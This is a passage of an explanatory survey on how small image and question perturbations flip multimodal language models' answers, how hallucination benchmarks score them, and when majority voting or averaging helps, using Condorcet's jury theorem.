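# Combining inputs and models to steady multimodal language models and reduce their hallucinations

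## What do perturbation, hallucination and ensembling mean for a multimodal model?

A multimodal language model (also called an MLLM, LVLM or VLM) takes images or other media together with text and answers in text. People use such models to describe photographs, read documents and answer questions about charts. A small change to the input, called a perturbation, such as shifting the image by a few pixels or rewording the question, can change the model's answer even when the correct answer stays the same. The model can also hallucinate, which means it mentions things that the image does not show. Ensembling is one way to address both problems, by combining a model's answers to several altered copies of the input or the answers of several models.

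### From an image to an answer

One example of an input to a multimodal model is a photograph of a woman talking on a mobile phone, with no bench in it, and the question "Is there a bench in the image?" The photograph comes from *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018), where a captioning system of the time described the woman as sitting on a bench.

A vision encoder, a neural network that turns pictures into numbers, first cuts the image into a grid of small squares called patches. LLaVA-1.5, an open model that many studies in this field use, takes images of 336 by 336 pixels and cuts them into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, which makes 24 × 24 = 576 patches. For each patch, the encoder produces a vector, a list of numbers that describes the patch in its surroundings. A projection module then translates the vectors into the numerical space in which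 the language model represents words (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, 2026, *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*). Designs differ in how much of the image they keep at this step. InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4, two other open models, compress the whole image into 32 vectors (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Beyond Single Models*).

The patch grid stays fixed, so shifting an image by four pixels slightly changes the content of nearly every patch, and the encoder returns slightly different vectors. A shift that no person would notice can therefore change the language model's input.

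The language model receives the image vectors and the question, which software has split into tokens (words or pieces of words). It then writes its answer one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, the logit. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(w) = exp(z(w)) / Σ exp(z(u))

Here z(w) is the logit of token w, and the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary. If "Yes" has a logit of 2, "No" has a logit of 1, and all other tokens have much lower logits, softmax gives "Yes" a probability of about 73% and "No" about 27%.

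A decoding method then chooses a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, so it returns "Yes" every time for this input. Sampling draws at random from the distribution, so it returns "No" in roughly 27 of 100 runs on the same photograph and question. A setting called temperature, which divides the logits before softmax, controls how random the draw is. At a temperature of 0.5 the share of "Yes" rises to 88%, and near zero sampling behaves like greedy decoding. This matters for any measurement of stability, because under sampling the answers to two versions of an image may differ by chance alone.

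For a yes/no question, the model's greedy answer depends on the gap between the two logits, which Bendre and colleagues call the margin. A perturbation changes that answer only if it changes the margin's sign, so an answer with a margin of 0.1 is easier to flip than one with a margin of 5. The margin measures how strongly the model prefers one answer, not whether that answer is correct.

Each chosen token becomes part of the input for the next step, which can lead to errors in longer answers. Once a model has written "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a", the sentence needs a word for something to sit on, and the preceding words alone make "bench" likely, even if the image shows no bench. The model would have avoided this problem if it had ended the caption after "cell phone".

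### Unstable, wrong and hallucinated answers

A perturbation is a change to the image or the question. It is benign if the correct answer stays the same, which depends on the question. For example, mirroring a photograph is benign for "Is there a bench?" but not for "Which hand is she holding the phone in?" An answer flip is a change in the model's final answer after a benign perturbation, whether or not the first answer was correct.

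Suppose the model answers "No" to the bench question for the original photograph and "Yes" for the copy shifted by four pixels. The answer is unstable, and one of the two replies must be wrong, but we cannot tell which from the change alone.

If the image shows a phone but the model answers "No" to "Is there a phone in the image?" for the original and every copy, its answer is stable but wrong. This error is an omission, because the model has failed to report something in the image but has not invented anything. Other wrong answers have little to do with the visible scene. If someone asks what year the phone's maker was founded, a wrong answer may come from an error in the model's general knowledge.

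A hallucination is output that the image does not support. A "Yes" to the bench question is a hallucination, and it is also a wrong answer because the question allows only two answers. In free text, a correct answer can still contain a hallucination. If the question is "What is the woman doing?", the reply "talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench" correctly describes the phone call but adds a bench that is not in the image.

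An answer can also be stable and hallucinated. A model shown ten benign variants of the photograph may answer "Yes" to the bench question every time. All ten answers are then hallucinations, but none of them flips, so a majority vote still returns "Yes".

There is reason to expect such cases, because an error that comes from words that usually go together is unlikely to disappear when the pixels change slightly. Rohrbach and colleagues studied hallucinated objects with two auxiliary models, one that predicted objects from the image alone and one that predicted the next word from the preceding words alone. In one of their examples, a captioning system described a plate of food "with broccoli and a fork", though there was no fork. The image-only model proposed a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table, while the text-only model ranked "fork" first.

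Papers define hallucination differently. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) separates intrinsic object hallucinations, which the image contradicts, from extrinsic ones, which nobody could verify from the image (a charger inside the woman's closed handbag, for instance). Li and colleagues sort hallucinations by content into invented objects, wrong attributes such as colour or size, and wrong relations between objects. They also count omitted objects as hallucinations. When judging an ensemble, it seems better to count omissions separately, because a system can reduce invented objects by mentioning fewer objects overall, and a single count would hide the resulting increase in omissions.

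### What each level of access permits

An input ensemble runs one model on several versions of the same input, while a model ensemble runs several models on the same input. In either case, the operator can combine only the results they can see.

Many users have only black-box access, meaning they can send inputs and read finished answers but cannot see the model's weights, activations (its internal numbers during a run) or full token probabilities. This is enough to combine answers, most simply by majority vote. Votes are easy to count when the answers are yes/no or multiple-choice. Captions rarely match word for word, so voting on them needs an extra step, such as breaking each caption into separate claims.

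Token probabilities allow token-level combination. All members of the ensemble start from the same partial answer, and each produces a distribution over the next token. The system averages the distributions, picks a token from the average, and adds that token to the partial answer of every member before the next step. With weights λ that add up to 1, the rule is

p(w) = λ₁p₁(w) + λ₂p₂(w) + … + λₙpₙ(w)

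Averaging probabilities can give a different answer from a majority vote. Suppose three copies of the photograph give "Yes" probabilities of 0.55, 0.52 and 0.10. A vote among the greedy answers is two to one for "Yes", but the average is 0.39, so the combined answer is "No". Averaging takes account of how strongly each member favours an answer, which a vote ignores. Whether this makes the result more accurate depends on how the members' errors are related.

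Averaging also requires a common vocabulary. Li and colleagues' method assumes that all its models share one, because otherwise the same position in two lists of scores can stand for different tokens. An input ensemble always meets this condition because it uses a single model. Contrastive decoding needs the same access to token scores as averaging, since it subtracts the scores for a distorted input from those for the original. Some services may return probabilities for only a few of the most likely tokens. That could be enough for a yes/no question, where two tokens carry almost all the probability, but it would work much less well for writing a caption.

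Operators who have the model's weights can train it further or intervene while it runs. Bendre and colleagues describe one such intervention, self-introspective decoding. It ranks the image vectors by how much attention they receive from the early layers, runs the model a second time with only the least informative ones, and subtracts the resulting scores from the original scores. Nobody can make this kind of intervention through a service that returns only text. Access to the model's internals also helps with diagnosis. For example, researchers can use the logit lens, which passes an intermediate state through the model's output layer, to see what the model would answer if processing stopped there.

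### How four benchmarks score hallucination

Four benchmarks from 2018 to 2023 recur in this research, and papers from September 2026 still use them. *RelCheck* (2026) uses POPE and MME, and *Beyond Attention Imbalance* (2026) uses MME, CHAIR and AMBER. Each benchmark leaves out something that matters for ensembles.

*Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) introduced **POPE**, a benchmark that tests for object hallucination with yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a bench in the image?" Half of the questions name objects that are present, and half name absent objects. The benchmark draws the absent objects at random, from the most common objects in the dataset ("popular"), or from those that most often appear with the objects in the picture ("adversarial"). The main score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "Yes" answers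 that are right) and recall (the share of present objects that the model confirms).

F1 can be misleading, because a model that answers "Yes" to everything gets an F1 of 66.7% (from 50% precision and 100% recall) even though its accuracy is 50%. Two POPE scores may also be based on different questions, since the size of the test varies. *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025) describes the large version, which has 500 images from each of three datasets and six questions per image in each of the three settings, for a total of 27,000 questions. *RelCheck* used 1,500.

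POPE detects some omissions, because answering "No" about an object that is present lowers recall. It does not detect wrong colours, numbers or positions, so *H-POPE* (2024) describes it as a test of coarse-grained hallucination. It also does not test what a model would write unprompted. The scoring looks for the words "yes" and "no", so it can misclassify a reply that contains neither.

The *MME* benchmark (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) has 14 subtasks, and hallucination studies usually use four of them. *Mitigating Hallucination in Multimodal LLMs with Layer Contrastive Decoding* (2025) assigns existence and count to object hallucination, and position and colour to attribute hallucination. Each of the four has 30 images, with one "yes" question and one "no" question per image. A subtask's score is the sum of accuracy (the percentage of questions answered correctly) and accuracy+ (the percentage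 of images with both questions answered correctly), so the maximum is 200.

The pairing penalises a habit of saying "Yes". A model that always does so scores 50 for accuracy and 0 for accuracy+. With only 30 images, one changed answer moves accuracy by 1.67 points. If it also completes or breaks a pair, it moves accuracy+ by 3.33, so a single flip can shift a subtask score by 5 points. Papers also differ in the scores they report; *Beyond Single Models* uses accuracy+ alone. Like POPE, this part of MME does not test free text, so it cannot count objects invented or left out in a caption.

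**CHAIR.** Rohrbach and colleagues designed this measure for captions. Software extracts the objects from a caption, maps synonyms to a common name ("player" becomes "person"), and compares the result with the objects that human annotators marked or mentioned for that image. There are two scores, and lower is better for both:

CHAIRi = hallucinated objects / all objects mentioned

CHAIRs = captions with at least one hallucinated object / all captions

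The caption with the bench mentions a woman, a phone and a bench, so its CHAIRi is 1/3. CHAIR checks only 80 types of object from MSCOCO, a widely used collection of annotated photographs, so it would not count an invented street lamp, a wrong colour or a wrong number. It does not count omissions either, which is fair because, as Rohrbach and colleagues argued, a caption is a summary and nobody expects it to list everything. But ignoring omissions becomes a problem when researchers use CHAIR to compare methods that change how much a model writes. Some studies therefore also report the share of real objects mentioned, as *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) does. In the POPE paper, Li and colleagues also objected that CHAIR depends on the wording of the prompt and the length of the caption.

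*AMBER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) combined both kinds of test. The model receives the instruction "Describe this image." for each of 1,004 images, and four measures apply to its descriptions. CHAIR is the share of mentioned objects that are not in the image, and Hal is the share of descriptions that mention any such object. Cog is the share of mentioned objects that annotators had listed beforehand as absent but likely to be hallucinated. Cover is the share of annotated objects that the description mentions, so it measures omission directly. The table shows how Cover differs from CHAIR, assuming the annotated objects are a woman, a phone, a handbag and a tree.

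| Caption | CHAIRi | Counts as hallucinated in CHAIRs | Cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench. | 1/3 | yes | 2/4 |
| A woman is talking on a cell phone. | 0 | no | 2/4 |
| A woman. | 0 | no | 1/4 |

AMBER also has yes/no questions about existence, attributes and relations, where "relation" means only whether two objects touch. It computes precision and recall with "no" as the target answer, while POPE uses "yes", so high recall on AMBER means the model rejects false suggestions. All its existence questions are about absent objects, so a model that always answers "no" would get them all right.

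AMBER does not count wrong attributes or relations in the free descriptions, or invented objects outside its list of 337 types. Wang and colleagues also warn that the extraction software may treat the colour "orange" as a fruit or extract "water" from "water bottle". The overall AMBER Score, ½ × (1 − CHAIR + F1), omits Cover, so a model can raise its score by describing less of the image.

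## How often do answers change when the input barely changes?

Benchmarks such as POPE and CHAIR normally show a model each image once, so their scores don't measure how the answer would change if the picture were slightly different. To measure that, researchers have to repeat the same question with altered copies of the input.

Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, tested this on five open models and two closed ones, using 27 altered copies of each image. Eight copies shift the picture sideways by 4 to 16 pixels, with the strip pushed off one edge reappearing at the other. Eight more add or crop a border 4 to 16 pixels wide. Three shrink the picture to 90% of its size, and two of these are padded back to the original dimensions. Two rotate it by 30 degrees, one in each direction, and six print short text such as 'Answer "Yes"' near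 the centre.

The language model Qwen3-8B wrote ten rephrasings of each question and translated it into 11 languages, with a request to answer in English. The researchers switched sampling off.

In one example, the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered "yes" to "Are there two monarch butterflies in the image?" It answered "no" when the picture was shifted two pixels to the left, and also when the question about the original picture was reworded as "Does the image show two monarch butterflies?"

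### Flips per copy and flips per image

The study reports two rates, which are easy to confuse:

flip rate per copy = altered copies with a changed answer / all altered copies

flip rate per image = images whose answer changes on at least one copy / all images

The main test set was NaturalBench, which pairs each question with two images that have different answers, so a model cannot do well by ignoring the picture. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had a flip rate of 7% per copy and 36% per image on this set. Across all five open models, flip rates ranged from 4% to 9% per copy and from 23% to 52% per image.

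The rate per image grows with the number of copies, because every extra copy is another chance to flip and no later copy can undo an earlier flip. Plain shrinking involves one copy per image, and both rates are 8%. Sideways shifting involves eight copies, and the rates are 6% and 17%. If copies flipped independently, each with probability q, the rate per image after n copies would be

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

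If each of an image's 27 copies had an independent 7% chance of flipping the answer, 86% of images would have at least one flip. The observed share was only 36%, so flips cluster in certain images. In those images, about five of the 27 copies flip the answer on average, while most images have no flips. Testing 100 copies per image would probably raise the 36% for the same model, so the figure means little without the number of copies tested.

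Rewording the question changes answers about as often as altering the image. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B on NaturalBench, at least one of ten rephrasings changed the answer to 33% of the questions, and at least one translation changed the answer to 39%. Only 43% of the questions kept the same answer under every visual and textual change. These figures are approximate, since the same breakdown puts the visual rate at 29% rather than 36%. The rate also varies by type of question. On SEED-Bench, a multiple-choice benchmark, shifting the image sideways changed the answer at least once for 31% of counting questions but only 14% of questions about the overall scene.

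Accuracy can barely change even when many answers do. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) tested newer open models with similar perturbations. Qwen3-VL-2B's answers on SEED-Bench changed at rates of 7.9% per copy and 37.6% per image. Among 27,944 sideways-shifted copies, 6.2% of the answers changed, but accuracy fell by less than 0.3 percentage points because 694 correct answers became wrong while 618 wrong answers became correct.

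A larger model is not necessarily steadier. Wani and colleagues found that the rate of changed answers per image rose from 47.1% in the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 to 67.1% in the 12-billion version, even though the larger model was more accurate. In Qwen2.5-VL, however, Rosenfeld and colleagues found that the rate fell from 52% in the 3-billion version to 36% in the 7-billion version.

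### Closed models and small changes in exposure

Rosenfeld and colleagues also tested two closed models of that period on 560 NaturalBench images. GPT-4o had flip rates of 14% per copy and 93% per image, and Gemini 2.0 Flash had 8% and 49%. GPT-4o's per-image rate comes almost entirely from the printed texts, which alone changed its answer for 92% of the images. Under every other kind of change, GPT-4o flipped on 8% of copies and Gemini on 6–8%, about the same as the much smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

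*Looks the Same, Answers Differently* (Jung, Jeong and colleagues, September 2026) used physics questions from M3CoT, a benchmark that requires several steps of reasoning, and changed only the exposure of the picture. It made each copy brighter or darker by 0.45 to 0.65 photographic stops, which multiplies or divides the light by about 1.4 to 1.6.

| Model | Accuracy on original images | Answer flips |
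|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 93.2% | 9.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.8% | 21.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 68.3% | 47.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 47.8% | 62.4% |

According to an appendix, each image had 15 randomly drawn exposure shifts. The flip rate appears to be the share of images whose answer flipped at least once, because GPT-5.5's 9.6% corresponds to 41 flips, which implies about 427 images. If it were the share of all copies, there would have been more than 600 flips. The rate per copy could then be anywhere from 0.6% (if each of the 41 images flipped once) to 9.6% (if they flipped every time). GPT-5.5's 9.6% is therefore not directly comparable with the 7% per copy that Rosenfeld and colleagues reported, and it doesn't show that nothing has improved.

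The more serious gap is that the closed models have no control. The appendix describes no repeated runs on the identical image, so some of their flips may be ordinary variation between runs. If a model gave a different answer to some question in 5% of runs on an unchanged image, it would have a 54% chance of appearing to flip on that question at least once in 15 attempts. Running the original image 15 times and subtracting the resulting flip rate would give a better estimate of exposure's effect.

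The evidence is stronger for the open models. Jung and colleagues ran them with greedy decoding and fixed computing settings, and repeating one complete setting reproduced all 1,040 outputs exactly. The flips also matter for accuracy, since the two open models were right on only about 30% of the inputs where their answers flipped. Some images seem to be difficult for several models, as 31 of the 41 that flipped GPT-5.5's answers also flipped Qwen3-VL-8B's.

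The same study introduces VisFlip, a framework for building a stability test around a particular model. It sorts altered copies by whether they changed that model's original answer. Researchers can then check whether a remedy, such as contrastive decoding, restores the original answers that flipped without changing the stable ones. VisFlip always compares against the model's original answer, even if it was wrong, so a good score does not imply better accuracy.

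Across VisFlip's nine combinations of dataset and visual change, Qwen3-VL-8B's flip rate ranges from 15.4% for lens smudges on robot scenes to 58.3% for contrast changes on medical images. The same exposure shifts changed the answers for 42.7% of the physics images in VisFlip's test set but 19.1% of the robot scenes, so the flip rate depends at least as much on the questions as on the distortion.

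Long answers may partly explain the high rates in physics. When Wani and colleagues scored the answer options directly, with no written reasoning, changes in brightness and contrast flipped Qwen3-VL-2B's answer on at most 1.8% of copies. At that rate, at least one of 15 independent copies would flip the answer for about 24% of images, half the share Jung and colleagues found for Qwen3-VL-8B. This comparison is only suggestive, because the models, the questions and possibly the size of the brightness change also differed.

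### Which changes are benign?

A changed answer is evidence of instability only if the perturbation was benign. A practical test is whether a careful person who sees only the altered input would still give the original correct answer. No kind of perturbation passes this test for every question.

| Change | Benign for | Not benign for |
|---|---|---|
| Sideways shift with wrap-around | "Is there a bench?" | "What is at the far left of the picture?" |
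| Narrow crop | "What is the woman holding?" | A question about small print at the edge |
| Rotation by 30 degrees | "What colour is the car?" | "Is the arrow pointing straight up?" |
| Exposure shift | "How many dogs are there?" | "Is this photograph underexposed?" |

Of the changes that Rosenfeld and colleagues used, rotation most clearly risks changing the correct answer, because NaturalBench contains questions such as "Is the squirrel climbing up?" They used a language model to separate the questions that depend on orientation from the rest, then rotated the images in steps of 30 degrees. Answers to orientation-dependent questions changed much more often, as they should. But a considerable number of the other answers changed too, so changes in the correct answer do not explain all the flips.

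Wani and colleagues also tested distortions that don't move any objects in the image. On 100 images, blur changed the answer for 8.0% of copies and JPEG compression for 7.4%, similar to the rates for geometric changes in their main experiment. The sample is small, but the result makes it harder to attribute the instability to objects changing position.

How severe a change looks does not reliably predict how much it lowers a model's accuracy. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) applied 49 kinds of distortion to images from MMBench, a general multiple-choice benchmark. A weak "glass blur", which resembles a view through frosted glass, reduced accuracy by an average of 8.1 points across nine open models, while severe darkening reduced it by 1.6. Turning the images upside down reduced accuracy more than 39 of the 42 distortions with graded severity did at their highest level,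 although some of that loss may come from questions about position whose correct answers had changed.

Saxena and colleagues call a mild distortion benign if it lowers accuracy by no more than one point. This helps find dangerous distortions, but it does not work as a definition here. The sideways shifts that Wani and colleagues tried would count as benign even if they had altered the correct answers, as long as gains and losses in accuracy cancelled out.

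Printing 'Answer "No"' on an image doesn't change the correct answer, but it gives the model an instruction. A changed answer may then show that the model follows text in images, not that it sees unreliably. The results of Rosenfeld and colleagues fit this reading. On questions whose correct answer was "yes", accuracy fell from 73% to 52% with 'Answer "No"' and rose to 81% with 'Answer "Yes"'. Accuracy hardly changed on questions with the options A and B, where neither instruction made sense.

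Wani and colleagues printed three kinds of box on the same images to separate the effect of an instruction from that of visual clutter. A box naming an answer option changed the model's answer on 19.2% of copies, compared with 6.4% for a box of random characters and 4.3% for an empty box. The first figure is somewhat inflated because the box always named an option the model had not chosen. It still seems best to report overlaid instructions separately from pixel shifts and blur, and closer to images deliberately made to mislead.

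Paraphrases need the same scrutiny, particularly when a language model writes them. *PSF-Med* (2026) lists pairs of chest X-ray questions to which MedGemma 4B, a medical model, gave opposite answers. One pair, "Is the lung hyperinflated?" and "Does this chest X-ray show signs of hyperinflation?", plainly has the same meaning. Other pairs are less convincing. The list treats "collapsed lung" as a paraphrase of pneumothorax (air around the lung) and "lung collapse" as a paraphrase of atelectasis (airless lung tissue), although pneumothorax and atelectasis are different conditions. A model could reasonably answer such a pair differently, so the wording, not the model, may cause at least some of these flips.

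Paraphrases can also change many answers with little effect on accuracy. In *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026), rewording changed between 3% and 38% of answers about breast density, depending on the model. The most sensitive model, InternVL, changed 37.6% of its answers, but its accuracy rose by only 1.3 points. Across models, most changes were from one wrong answer to another.

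A model that always answers "Yes" never changes its answer, so a complete test of a multimodal model would also include input changes that should alter the answer. *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (Lee, 2025) does this for encoders that match images with captions, testing both whether scores stay about the same when the caption is paraphrased and whether they drop when it becomes false.

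### Near ties or large swings?

Two findings about the cause of flips seem to point in different directions. Rosenfeld and colleagues plotted the probability of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answer to the butterfly question against the size of the shift. They stress that the probability swung widely rather than hovering around 50% and occasionally crossing it.

Jung and colleagues looked for where written reasoning diverges. They gave the model the original and the altered image with the same partial answer and compared its choice of next token. Whenever the choices differed, they recorded a divergence, supplied the same token to both runs and continued. They collected 2,775 divergences and 88,071 other tokens, all from answers that eventually flipped.

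For each token they measured the margin, the difference between the two highest probabilities. (Bendre and colleagues use the difference between logits instead.) A margin of 0.3 could mean probabilities of 65% and 35%. The margin was below 0.3 for 93.0% of the tokens where the runs diverged, compared with 11.7% of the others. Most divergences therefore occur where the top two probabilities are close, but only about 20% of the low-margin tokens in this sample were divergences, because far more tokens did not diverge.

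The two findings are compatible because a near tie between words early in a long answer can lead to a different but confident conclusion, which greatly changes the probability of the final answer. In one example from Jung and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-8B wrote identical text for two nearly identical robot scenes until it chose "a new task" for one and "another task" for the other, then predicted different actions.

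That explanation does not cover the butterfly question, which takes a one-word answer and leaves no earlier text to diverge. But this single example shows only that large swings happen, not that they are typical, and 7% of the divergences that Jung and colleagues recorded also had margins of 0.3 or more. Other data from Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest that uncertainty matters for short answers as well, since visual stability correlated with the model's confidence at 0.76. Stable answers were also more often correct. A plot of the swings for many one-word answers would show which pattern is more common.

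When the model reasons at length, its confidence on the original image is less useful for predicting whether its answer will change. Jung and colleagues found that the chance of an answer flipping stayed between 48% and 60% whatever the margin in the original run. This may be because a long answer involves many choices, and a summary of all of them gives little information about the one that a perturbation will change.

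The studies also differ on what happens inside the models. Rosenfeld and colleagues found that, at every layer, perturbations that flip the answer change activations more than those that don't. Jung and colleagues found that the changes were almost equal in size (15.2 for flips and 15.6 for non-flips) but differed in direction. One possible reason is that Rosenfeld's earlier study mixed strong and weak kinds of perturbation, and the strong ones produced both more flips and larger changes.

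### Does a perturbed image cause more hallucination?

Flip rates do not show whether perturbed images make hallucination worse, because a flip from "No" to "Yes" can introduce a hallucination and the reverse can remove one. *Hallu-PI* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark with 1,260 perturbed images, was an early attempt to measure this directly. For nine of its 12 models, it reports CHAIR scores, where lower is better, before and after four groups of ordinary distortions. One group, "digital", covers changes such as compression, pixelation and elastic warping.

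| Model | Before | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 66.1 | 66.9 | 68.4 | 60.9 | 65.4 |
| Gemini-Pro Vision | 57.3 | 60.0 | 59.7 | 58.5 | 61.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 68.9 | 70.1 | 68.7 | 68.0 | 74.5 |
| CogVLM | 62.0 | 68.2 | 68.6 | 67.9 | 69.8 |
| Mean of all nine models | 67.3 | 68.8 | 69.7 | 67.9 | 71.7 |

On average, these distortions raised CHAIR by 0.6 to 4.4 points, a modest increase relative to the scores before distortion, though GPT-4V's score improved under simulated weather. The smaller differences deserve little weight because Ding and colleagues report GPT-4V's accuracy+ under weather effects as 47.8 in one place and 40.1 in another.

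Their larger effects come from changes that do not count as benign perturbations. When annotators joined four pictures into a grid and asked about one of them, the share of GPT-4V's descriptions with a hallucination rose from 63.3% to 98.3%. After cropping, the share rose from 33.3% to 73.3%, but many of the cropped pictures showed letters of the alphabet, and the annotators had to write new questions and answers for them. These tasks are harder, so the increases do not measure the effect of a barely visible change.

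*Hallucination Mitigation for Large Vision-Language Models via Implicit Feature Stabilization* (2026) tested only one modified version of LLaVA-1.5. It found that noise and masking increased hallucination on AMBER, while rotation and cropping did the least harm. Masking removed 30% or 60% of the image patches, which can easily hide the object in question. By contrast, rotation was the most disruptive change for most of the open models that Rosenfeld and colleagues tested, so the distortions that flip the most answers may not be the ones that add the most hallucinations.

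On yes/no questions, perturbations can even reduce the hallucination score. Wani and colleagues found that perturbations pushed answers to POPE's adversarial questions towards "No", which removed some false claims that an object was present but also lowered recall. With a blank image, the model answered "No" to nearly every question. It seems that perturbations weaken the visual evidence and move the model back towards answering "No", so part of the apparent gain comes from the model confirming fewer objects.

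## Why should combining answers help, and when does it make them worse?

A multimodal model's answer can depend on accidents, such as how the image lines up with the patch grid. If these accidents push the answer in different directions, a majority vote over several attempts should cancel some of their effects. The classic mathematical argument for this comes from the French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet. In a 1785 essay, he used probability theory to work out when people can trust the decisions of juries and voters, as Swetz and Barnett recount in *Mathematical Treasures*.

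### Condorcet's jury theorem

Suppose an odd number n of voters choose between two answers, one of which is correct. Each voter is right with the same probability p, independently of whether the others are right. The probability that exactly k voters are right is C(n,k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n. Summing this over every k above n/2 gives the probability that the majority is right.

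With five voters who are each right 70% of the time, the calculation is:

- three right: 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 0.309
- four right: 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 = 0.360
- five right: 0.7⁵ = 0.168

The total is 0.837, so the majority is right 83.7% of the time. If each voter is right 40% of the time, the three terms are 0.230, 0.077 and 0.010, and the majority is right only 31.7% of the time.

To see why 50% is the dividing line, add two voters to a group of 2m + 1. They can change the result only if the group was split by a single vote and both newcomers side with the minority. Write q for 1 − p. The newcomers turn a wrong majority into a right one with probability C(2m+1,m) pᵐ⁺²qᵐ⁺¹, and a right majority into a wrong one with probability C(2m+1,m) pᵐ⁺¹qᵐ⁺². The difference is

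C(2m+1,m) (pq)ᵐ⁺¹ (p − q)

which is positive if p is above 50% and negative if p is below it. Starting from one voter and adding these differences gives

p + (p − q)(pq + 3p²q² + 10p³q³ + …)

*Probabilité*, an encyclopaedia article by Condorcet also from 1785, gives the same series, with different letters, for the majority of 2t + 1 judgments. For five voters, the second bracket has two terms, and 0.7 + 0.4 × (0.21 + 0.1323) is again 0.837.

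| Voters | Majority right if p = 70% | Majority right if p = 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 40.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 35.2% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 31.7% |
| 11 | 92.2% | 24.7% |

As the number of voters grows, the first column of results approaches 100% and the second approaches zero.

### Accuracy on one question and accuracy on a benchmark

For an input ensemble, p is defined separately for each question, as the share of all permitted altered copies that the model answers correctly. If the system draws copies at random, their answers are independent and each is correct with probability p, so the theorem applies exactly.

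The correct answer to the question about the bench is "No". If the model answers "No" on 40% of the copies, a single copy produces a hallucination 60% of the time, a vote among five copies 68.3% of the time, and a vote among 11 copies 75.3% of the time. Adding copies makes the answer steadier but also more likely to be wrong.

A benchmark score is the average of p over many questions, and p can vary from one question to another. For example, a model scores 70% if it is right on 90% of copies for six questions in ten and on 40% of copies for the other four. The table shows how voting affects this model's accuracy and its stability, measured as the chance that two separate batches of copies lead to the same combined answer.

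| Copies per vote | Accuracy | Two batches agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 72.4% | 78.5% |
| 5 | 72.2% | 81.6% |
| 11 | 69.8% | 85.1% |
| Limit | 60.0% | 100% |

Three copies raise accuracy slightly. Beyond three, accuracy on the easy questions has little room to improve, while accuracy on the hard ones keeps falling. Stability rises throughout, so stability and accuracy are separate goals. An evaluation that counted only answer flips would score 11 copies above three in this case, even though 11 copies are less accurate than one.

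The limit of 60% is the share of questions on which most copies lead to the right answer. *Jury Theorems*, Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the same limit for human voters. A very large group is right whenever the circumstances favour the truth, and half the time when they favour neither side. The entry also shows that larger groups never do worse if, for every distance from 50%, questions that far above it are at least as common as questions that far below it. The example breaks this condition because it has many questions at 40% and none at 60%.

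Average accuracy can also hide a difference between the two answers. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Condorcet jury theorem*, Condorcet implicitly assumed that jurors are as likely to convict an innocent person as to free a guilty one. But one answer is often easier to recognise than the other, according to *Jury Theorems*, a handbook chapter by Dietrich and Spiekermann. A multimodal model that leans towards "Yes" might be right on 95% of copies when an object is present and 45% when it is absent. On a test with equal numbers of both, its accuracy is 70%, and a vote among five copies leaves it almost unchanged at 70.3%. But the vote reduces omissions from 5% to 0.1% of the questions about present objects and increases hallucinations from 55% to 59.3% of the questions about absent ones.

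With more than two possible answers, the correct one can win a vote without a majority. Dietrich and Spiekermann cite a 2001 result by List and Goodin showing that each voter only needs to be more likely to choose the correct answer than any particular wrong one. If a model picks the right option on 40% of copies and each of three wrong options on 20%, a large vote will almost always be right. The vote will almost always be wrong if the model still picks the right option on 40% of copies but picks one wrong option on 45%.

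Nair-Kanneganti, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing LLM Response Trustworthiness Using Voting Ensembles*, built this idea into a model of text-only language models. In their model, as the ensemble grows, its accuracy on a given question tends to 100% if the correct answer is more frequent than the most common wrong answer, to 50% if the two are tied, and to zero if it is less frequent. Answers scattered over other options only slow this convergence.

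In their experiments, the gains from voting fell short of the simple theorem. When Llama 3 8B read heart-surgery notes and reported how badly a valve leaked, voting raised accuracy from 70% to 74%. Even three independent voters, each right 70% of the time on every note, would have reached at least 78.4%. In a test of arithmetic without written working, combining 50 runs of the larger Llama 3 70B was no more accurate than a single run. Voting helped once the model wrote out its working, possibly because the correct answer was then the most frequent one on more questions.

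### The effective number of voters

Some methods average scores instead of counting votes. The effect of averaging depends on how strongly the members' scores move together from question to question. Suppose each of n members produces a score with variance s² (the average squared distance from its mean), and every pair of members has the same correlation ρ, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means that they move in lockstep. The variance of the sum has n terms of s², one for each member, and n(n − 1) terms of ρs², one for each ordered pair. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

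[ns² + n(n − 1)ρs²] / n² = s²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Independent members would give a variance of s²/n. Asking how many independent members would produce the same variance as n correlated ones leads to the effective number of voters:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) applies this formula, which survey statisticians call the Kish effective sample size, to groups of related multimodal models. The table uses the paper's average correlation between models of the same family, ρ = 0.67.

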